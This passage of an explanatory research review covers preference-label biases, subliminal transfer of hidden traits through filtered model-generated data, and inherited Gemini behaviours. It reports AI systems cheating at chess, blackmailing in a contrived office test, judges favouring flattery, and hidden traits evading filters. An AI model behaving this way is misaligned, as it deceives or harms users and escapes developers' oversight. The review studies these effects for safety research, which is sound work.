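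Training on SHP gave the worst results, with all three models scoring below their untrained baselines. This is weak evidence against human writing, since votes also reward jokes and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. The main text also reports results for training on HH, but the appendix lists HH only as a test set, so those results are hard to use. The best human result on helpfulness therefore comes from AI-written answers with human labels, and the study did not test answers that people wrote in the role of an assistant.

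The synthetic arm changes the prompts, answers and labels all at once. It also had an advantage in the helpfulness test because its conversations were built to resemble HH, the source of the test's questions and reference answers. Every generation prompt included a sample HH conversation, and a filter matched HH's lengths. HH examples average 180 tokens, while HelpSteer3 examples average 1,052. For summaries, the model that labelled the synthetic pairs and the judge that scored the final test had similar instructions, which stressed coverage, accuracy and coherence and gave little weight to the poster's tone. A model trained on these labels should do well with such a judge, whether or not people would agree with its scores.

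Still, the judge agreed with two members of the team nearly as often as they agreed with each other. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it matched one 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the two matched each other 80% of the time.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried combining the sources. They spent $13,000 per run, and although 95% to 99% of it went to human data, each run still had more synthetic examples than human ones. On summarisation, Llama models trained on both sources won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Nearly every other mixture also did worse than the better of the two sources. Lee and colleagues had also found that adding AI feedback to human feedback didn't improve on human feedback alone. Perhaps the two sets of labels reward conflicting things, or perhaps each source just dilutes the other. Win rates can't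 distinguish these explanations, but comparing the labels directly might.

### Finding out what a set of labels rewards

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to read preferences out of a dataset without guessing in advance what to look for. It works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's gives the difference between the two.
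2. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of some property, and a negative value means that answer B does.
3. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method discards descriptions that don't track the feature.
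4. A logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts the label when the difference in length stays fixed.

The regression for one feature is

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

where $D$ is 1 if A has more of the property and 0 if B does, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) The reported effect is the average of $\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma\ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma\ell)$ over the pairs where the feature is active.

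Movva and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which emojis raise the win rate by 15 points. Suppose $\alpha = -0.3$ and $\beta = 0.6$. For two answers of typical relative length, A then has a 57% chance of winning when it has more emojis and a 43% chance when B does. The 15 points are the approximate difference between these two chances, so they don't mean that the answer with more emojis wins 65% of the time.

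The SAE is applied to the output of a separate embedding model, not to the activations of a model trained on the labels. Its features therefore describe the answers in the data rather than a trained model's internal strategy.

The table gives some of the effects found in five datasets. LMArena is a public website where users choose between two models' answers, and Community Alignment contains choices between answers that one model wrote to reflect different values.

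| Dataset | Source of labels | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | website users | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
| HH | crowdworkers | neutral tone without profanity (+14) | going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| Community Alignment | annotators | direct, practical answers (+36) | prose instead of lists (−48) |
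| Reddit | votes | informal language (+7) | brief replies without substance (−12) |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | lists or steps (+27) | short, minimal answers (−34) |

Human labels reward different things in different datasets. Crowdworkers penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users penalised refusals, often choosing toxic content instead. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH. A model trained on human preferences could therefore learn to refuse more often or less often, depending on who supplied the labels.

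AI labels also depend on how the developers set up the task. In the Tülu 3 data, answers that fulfilled requests that violated content guidelines did 10 points better than refusals. The labeller, GPT-4o, is safety-trained, but harmlessness wasn't among the four criteria it scored.

The method misses part of what drives the labels. Movva and colleagues measured how well it predicts labels with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over datasets, the SAE features scored 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same labels. On HH, the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over chance. But the features do match reasons that annotators give. In Community Alignment, 60% of written explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

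### Where AI judges and people diverge

Comparing labels across datasets doesn't separate the effect of the labeller from the effects of the prompts, answers and instructions. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, avoided this problem by having three AI judges label the same 27,734 answer pairs that people had labelled. The pairs came from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer.

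| Judge | Agreement with people | Average agreement with the other judges | Chose the second answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

Each pair has only two answers, so two judges who both disagree with the human choice must agree with each other. Suppose each judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs and with the other judge on 82%. Then both disagree with the human choice on 21% of pairs, so when one judge disagrees with it, the other does too about 70% of the time. If their disagreements with people were unrelated, that figure would be 30%, and the judges would agree with each other on only 58% of pairs.

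This could mean that AI judges share preferences that humans don't, or that many human labels are noisy and careful judges tend to reject the same ones. Human annotators agree with each other only 63% of the time on the HH helpfulness data.

In the feature analysis, random noise in the human labels pulls every effect for people towards zero but can't reverse its direction, so the most convincing differences between people and AI judges are those in direction. All three AI judges favoured answers built around concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. Claude was also the only labeller to penalise answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limits of being an AI.

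Other gaps are harder to interpret. Both people and AI judges disliked answers framed around growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy, but the effect was at least seven points more negative for the judges. Noise in the human labels could produce this gap. For answers that fulfilled harmful requests, the effects were about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people, which fits earlier findings that AI judges are more favourable to refusals.

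GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. This resembles the self-preference that Schaffelder and Gatt measured after fine-tuning, but part of the gap may come from GPT-5.1 reacting to an answer's safety rather than its origin. The feature for harmful content was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 picked the OpenAI answer and people didn't.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on academic and legal advice from Reddit, where it agreed with the votes only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They don't explain this result. If the preferred and rejected answers were accidentally swapped, 70% agreement would appear as 30%. The study's findings about legal advice, such as GPT-5.1's tendency to choose against answers that point to outside resources, are hard to rely on until someone explains the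 low agreement.

A more specialised comparison gives firmer evidence that human and AI labels reward different things. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. The human labels came from 102 researchers, and four open models labelled the same pairs. A regression held length, distinct content and other properties of the citations constant. The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation.

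| Property of the answer | Researchers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| more varied sources | +1.8 points | +5.2 to +7.5 points |
| more citations in total | −3.5 points | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, not significant for Gemma and Qwen |
| greater length | not significant | strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork |

Noise would shrink all the human effects by roughly the same proportion. But the judges' effect is three to four times as large as the researchers' for varied sources, while two of the judges show no clear effect for the number of citations. So the judges seem to weigh these properties differently than people do.

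The researchers could open the cited papers, while the judges saw only the answers. The judges could see that the citations were varied but couldn't check whether they supported the claims. Labels made this way can reward a shortcut, because varied sources often accompany careful work, but a model can add them without doing that work.

Neither human nor AI preference labels are clean. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several preference datasets with an independent reward model. The reward model often disagreed with GPT-4's labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, and with labels derived from average scores in HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3. But reward models have biases too, so a disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the reward model was wrong.

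### From a cue in the labels to a strategy in the model

A model can lower its training loss by using any cue that predicts the label, even one the labeller didn't care about, so any such cue is a possible shortcut. Movva and colleagues note that their own features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained reward models rely on such cues, including length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to add more of it, then rewrote the results to take it out, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in the cue. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

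On average across the five cues, people were less likely to choose a response with more of the cue (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people most often on vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and least often on list structure, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

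This study compares trained models with people, so it doesn't show that AI labels cause more bias than human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the labels that trained these reward models as human choices, and those labels already favoured answers with these cues. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the labels favoured the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon.

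Even a small tilt like this can have a large effect on a language model. Suppose two answers differ only in one cue, and the reward model has learned exactly that the answer with the cue, $y_1$, wins with probability $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(p/(1-p))$. Putting this into the formula for the best possible model under RLHF gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

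With $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is raised to the tenth power. If the starting model was equally likely to write either version, a 54.4% preference for jargon leads the trained model to write the jargon version 85% of the time. A 65.5% preference for lists leads it to write lists more than 99% of the time. This calculation is idealised and assumes that the jargon itself caused the preference in the labels. But it shows why two sets of labels that agree on most pairs could produce models that write quite differently.

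The reward-model results call for caution for the same reason. The tests recorded only which version scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that favored jargon by 54% to 46% on every pair would count as choosing jargon 100% of the time. The figures show that the cues affected the scores, but they can make slight reliance on a cue look heavy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three AI judges, which is closer to AI labelling. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Labels from these judges would probably have rewarded flattery more than labels from the people in the study. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may differ.

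Changing the preference data changes what a reward model rewards. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, choosing the pairs in which people had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on a safety test where chance is 25%. One trained on the data with reversed labels scored 46.2%, with no clear change in its other abilities. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a good answer beat a worse one that had been rewritten to contain a cue such as jargon or flattery. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for flattery and lists.

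These experiments show that labels change a reward model's behaviour, but neither examined how the reward model computes its scores. They are even less direct evidence about the internal strategies of a language model trained with that reward, and DPO has no separate reward model to inspect.

A result from Community Alignment shows why we can't tell from the labels alone what they reward. Answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost by 34 points, although most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as in response to a request for formal outfit ideas. A model could learn from these pairs to avoid going off topic or to avoid sustainability. Both strategies fit the labels equally well, and they would produce different answers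 only when the question is about sustainability.

Labels from an AI judge that made the same choices would also be consistent with both strategies. Tracing a trained model's behaviour back to individual preference pairs could show which labels made it more likely to avoid the subject, but not which of the two strategies it had learned.

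## Can model-generated data pass on traits that its text does not show?

Developers can find jargon, lists and refusals in a dataset and filter them out. Data written by a model can also pass on traits of that model that neither people nor other models can find in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* and demonstrated it with a preference for owls.

### The owl experiment

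The experiment has five steps:

1. Cloud and colleagues turned a model into a teacher by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, to love owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining prompts and replies. The student never saw the system prompt.
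5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The two controls were the original model with no extra training and a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt. The second matters more because it shows what training on numbers does by itself.

Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the main result for GPT-4.1 models, from the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Students of a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named it over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

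Cloud and colleagues checked whether some trace of owls had got past the filter, which would explain the result. They asked other models to spot the trait in the data, both with direct instructions and with examples, and neither method worked reliably. They also read many of the sequences themselves and found nothing.

A GPT-4.1 nano student picked up the preference for owls from numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. This is stronger evidence that the numbers contained no readable message about owls, because a different model should have been able to pick up such a message too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

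Neither the experiment nor the later studies of the effect included a comparison group trained on human data. The closest substitute is data from a teacher built on a different base model, because that teacher, like a human writer, doesn't share the student's starting weights.

### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of imitating the teacher cannot, to first order, move the student's weights against the direction in which training moved the teacher's. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to what the teacher learned.

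Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives how much each output on the training inputs responds to a small change in each weight. Near the shared start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

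Here the product $\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S$ equals a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. A negative product would mean that the two changes point in partly opposite directions.

This can happen in a model with only two weights, whose output on an input $x$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The teacher and student both start at $w = (0,0)$, and training moves the teacher to $w = (1,0)$. The student then trains on a single input, $(1,1)$, where the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is $0.1 \times (1-0) \times (1,1)$, so the student moves to $(0.1, 0.1)$.

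The student was not trained on the input $(1,0)$, but its output there has risen from 0 to 0.1, a tenth of the teacher's output of 1. Its output on $(0,1)$ is also 0.1, although the teacher's is 0, so the student has gained a response that the teacher lacks. Further training on $(1,1)$ alone would move the student's weights to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which match the teacher's output on $(1,1)$ but not on the other two inputs. If the student also trained on $(1,-1)$, only the teacher's weights would fit both training inputs.

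The guarantee can also be empty. On the input $(0,1)$ both models output 0, so the student doesn't move at all.

Human-written targets carry no such guarantee. If a person supplies the target $y$ and the student's current output is $f$, the step is $\eta J^\top (y - f)$, and its product with $\Delta_T$ is $\eta\,(y-f)\cdot J\Delta_T$, which can have either sign. Suppose a person labels the input $(1,1)$ with −1. The student's weights move to $(-0.1,-0.1)$, and its output on $(1,0)$ is now −0.1, the opposite of the teacher's response. A label of 1 would have produced the same step as the teacher's target. The teacher's target came from a change to the same weights, which makes the product a square, so it cannot be negative. A person's target need not correspond to any particular change in the student's weights. A model can still pick up people's traits from the content or style of their text,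 but this theorem gives no reason to expect it to pick up a trait from unrelated text.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activity. They also found that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a constant term in the network, so a prompted teacher is close to one whose weights have changed.

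This also fits what happens when a model trains on its own unselected samples, where the updates from individual tokens cancel on average. The owl prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, so the updates no longer cancel, and their average points from the unprompted model towards the prompted one.

### Does the guarantee survive real training?

The theorem covers only the first training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps, using small networks and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare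 outputs on random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that best matches the spare outputs with the direction that improves digit classification. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When they removed the shared component from every step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%. So even a very weak alignment can add up to a real ability over enough steps.

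How much of a trait passes depends on what the student imitates. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of spare outputs limits how much of the teacher's change can pass, and that random noise works better than structured images because it activates more of the network. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested a narrower channel by training a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then having the student copy only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, fully connected student reached about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, while small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none of it. The theorem rules out movement in the wrong direction, but it doesn't guarantee that a noticeable amount of the trait will pass.

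### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

A more realistic case than training on lists of numbers is training on text that a model has rewritten, since developers often use models to clean up or expand human data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether the rewording alone can pass on a preference. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased them as faithfully as possible. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They then trained a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with one trained on paraphrases written without the animal prompt.

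| Teacher's animal | Gain from unrelated sentences | Gain from sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

In the last column, a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and the student's preference for dolphins still increased. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, the preference was 34%, compared with 32% for the untrained model, so frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the increase.

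The gains are smaller than the 48 points that owl numbers produced in the original experiment, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. Gisler and colleagues checked the paraphrases with models and some manual inspection but did not have people rate their fidelity systematically, so subtle differences in meaning may remain.

If the result holds for other traits, human answers that a model has reworded are not purely human data, even when every fact and opinion in them came from a person. The risk depends on which model rewords them. A model that rewords answers for its own training, with no special prompt, has no trait that the student lacks, but a model with the same base and different post-training does have such traits.

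### Which tokens carry the signal?

There are two main accounts of which part of the data carries the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed one of them, token entanglement. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher model that favors owls would produce "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to produce "owl".

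Schrodi and colleagues proposed the other account, based on divergence tokens. These are the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next numbers. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi's team found that the trait still passed when training used only tokens that weren't entangled with the animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss eliminated the effect.

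The two accounts may apply to different data. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entangled tokens were necessary and sufficient when students learned from a teacher's probabilities on noise. Entangled tokens had only a small effect with ordinary number sequences, where divergence tokens may account for most of the transfer.

It is also unclear how much the order of the numbers matters. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal in the original experiments, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But when *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with resampled ones in very small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. At least in those models, much of the signal doesn't depend on the teacher's exact sequences.

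These results don't explain why only some animal preferences transfer, but Blank and colleagues found a good predictor of which ones do. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's steering vector to the untrained model and measured how often the model then named the animal. The more often it did, the more strongly a student tended to acquire the preference. Students acquired no preference for the four animals where the vector had no effect.

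### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which training can change each weight matrix. This limit is called the rank, and full fine-tuning does not have one.

Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 number sequences at a range of LoRA ranks. The preference for cats passed to the students most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Each effect weakened at ranks above and below its peak and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that AI research agents found the same rise and fall with rank.

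*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief's team had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

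With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. The extra training steps weren't the reason, because students with high-rank adapters that went through the same 10,000 sequences 40 times still had a weaker preference than those that saw 25,800 different sequences twice.

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a stronger teacher, using a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. The prompt worked clearly in only one of the four models, while the steering vector worked in all four, including under full fine-tuning.

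| Supposed requirement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Nief and colleagues: no transfer with full fine-tuning on 10,000 sequences | Feng and colleagues: strong transfer with 500,000; Morgulis and Hewitt: transfer from a steered teacher |
| An optimiser that rescales the step for each weight | Blank and colleagues: plain gradient descent failed | Feng and colleagues: it worked with 100,000 different sequences; Nief and colleagues and Morgulis and Hewitt also got it to work |
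| The same system prompt in training and testing | Nief and colleagues: a wolf preference of 50% fell to 13% without the prompt | Nief and colleagues: transfer sometimes occurred with an empty system prompt |

The first two requirements no longer look convincing. But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in each setup, so a developer who tuned for something else would probably see a weaker trait than they report.

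The third requirement is still a serious limit, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the system prompt used in training. In Nief's experiments, students trained with a system prompt that called them ChatGPT named the wolf up to 98% of the time under that prompt, but about 1% under Qwen's default prompt. Even in the exception, the effect depended on shared context, in the form of the formatting tokens that appear in every conversation. A developer who tests a model under one system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

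Limiting how much a model changes during training may not protect it from hidden traits, and can even strengthen them. Feng and colleagues found that penalties keeping high-rank students closer to their original weights strengthened the hidden preference. Raising $\beta$ in DPO, the constant that holds the model near its frozen copy, had the same effect. Their explanation is that a strong constraint favours simple changes, and "prefer cats" may be a simpler way to predict the teacher's numbers than memorising them.

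### What passes besides a favourite animal

Most alignment traits are more complex than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder traits. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and filtered out anything related to counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27% to 44% at counting letters. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at 27%. When the team restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 60%.

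Students also learned conditional behaviour. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In a chess task that a model could win only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In both cases, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. Ordinary synthetic data contains only the text, so the letter-counting result is more relevant to it.

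The counting result also suggests that students may learn more than a steering vector. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find raised accuracy to 49%, but the model steered with it never answered correctly when the true count was higher than any in the teacher's training. The best student got 11% of those questions right.

Model-generated data can pass on a topic without passing on the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For cats, the students mostly acquired the topic. Attitude mattered for the colour crimson, which was named as a favourite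 in 65% of answers from students of crimson-lovers but only 3% from students of crimson-haters. A student can therefore give the same answer as its teacher for a different reason, and a teacher trained to avoid a topic might produce students that bring it up more often.

A trait can also survive several rounds of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained each new model on numbers generated by the previous one, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same base model. The preference for owls remained after ten generations in all three chains. These experiments used deliberately built teachers, so they don't show whether ordinary training pipelines pass on habits this way.

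### Labels, scores and selected human data

A teacher can pass on a trait without writing any of the text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased student write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, which was the same model with a prompt to love a particular animal, picked the best and the worst. Training the student on these pairs with DPO raised its preference for the judge's animal compared with a control, and swapping the labels lowered it. The effect was weak for pandas. The main experiment took its labels from the probabilities the judge assigned to each sequence. Most AI labellers give a written verdict instead, and the team tested that method only in a preliminary way.

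Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge model can also pass a hidden trait to a student through the scores it gives in reinforcement learning, even though the student trains only on its own outputs.

Filtering data by its meaning does not always stop traits from passing on. Feng and colleagues describe earlier research that reported transfer between model families even from filtered data. Diluting the data may not work either, because adding clean data can strengthen a hidden effect.

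Human text with human labels can still pass on a model's trait if a model selects the examples. Feng and colleagues used a model prompted to love owls to select pairs from existing preference datasets, including SHP, which consists of Reddit comments and votes. Models trained on the SHP pairs acquired the preference for owls, although no model had written those comments or changed a label. Developers routinely use models to filter human data, so comparing human and model-generated data fairly requires recording who selected the examples as well as who wrote and labelled them.

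## Do models in ordinary training pipelines inherit their teachers' habits?

In the owl experiments, researchers gave the teachers their traits on purpose. In an ordinary training pipeline, the teacher is a released model with habits nobody planned, and the developer tries to filter out answers that show unwanted habits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2026 that this filtering often fails. The habits that a student still picks up from the model that wrote its example answers are known as hereditary traits.

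### What supervised fine-tuning contributes to Gemini

Google trains its Gemini models with SFT and then with further stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat on a timing script. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and had another model check the responses for unwanted behaviour.

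The SFT-only models scored about the same as the production models across these tests. The team had expected the later stages to matter more.

The comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because it didn't test a model that had only been pretrained. The team acknowledges that the checks on user prompts probably produced many false positives, and a steady rate of false positives makes two models look alike even when they differ. Some readers suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result wouldn't apply to other developers' models. The team doesn't claim that it applies to other model families. But if these behaviours are already present after SFT, the example answers are a sensible place to look for their source.

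### One set of prompts, four sets of answers

In a follow-up post the same month, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind looked for that source by comparing Gemini's pipeline with that of Olmo 3, a model with openly published training data. The experiment has four steps:

1. Take the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data.
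2. Collect four sets of answers to these prompts. One is Olmo's original set, which the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each set.
4. Score every copy on three behaviours that Gemini shows after its own SFT, and score the teachers on the same tests where possible.

Since the starting model and the prompts stay fixed, any consistent difference between the copies has to come from the answers. Models wrote all four sets of answers, so the experiment compares model teachers with one another, and none of the copies was trained on human data.

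The first behaviour is date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The team gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted the responses that expressed this doubt. The second is blackmail in a contrived office scenario, adapted from a test by Anthropic, where the model reads company emails and could use an affair as leverage.

The third is negative emotion, which the team measured with a version of a test from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026). The tester repeatedly tells the model that its answer is wrong, and a grader scores the distress in its replies from 0 to 10. In the original study, over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, reached a score of 5 or more. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the share was below 1%.

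| Behaviour | With Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers | With other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| date confusion | persisted | fell |
| blackmail | persisted | fell |
| negative emotion | lower than after Gemini's own SFT | about as low |

The students' scores for date confusion and blackmail broadly followed their teachers'. But the students showed less date confusion than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so they weren't just copying each trait at a fixed strength.

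Olmo almost never notices the opportunity for blackmail, so its low blackmail rate may only reflect a lack of ability. The Gemini copy trained on Olmo's answers usually did notice, only slightly less often than the other copies, and when it did, it had the lowest rate of blackmail. Lost ability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in blackmail.

Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the answers. Something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts, or to the answers paired with them, seems to produce most of the negative emotion. Pretraining may also contribute, since Olmo's base model scored well below Gemini's when both were trained on answers from Olmo. Soligo and colleagues found little difference between the base models of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, but they tested how those models continued a half-written reply, and they didn't include Gemini.

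### Why replacing answers worked when deleting prompts did not

The team then mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the same 10,000 prompts. When it chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail rate was noisier, and blackmail appeared at a lower share of Gemini answers than date confusion did.

A small group of prompts could determine whether the model learned a trait. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a Gemini or Olmo answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. Training on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest produced date confusion, and reversing the mixture removed it. The role-play prompts affected blackmail in the same way. But when the team deleted either group of prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the corresponding trait hardly changed.

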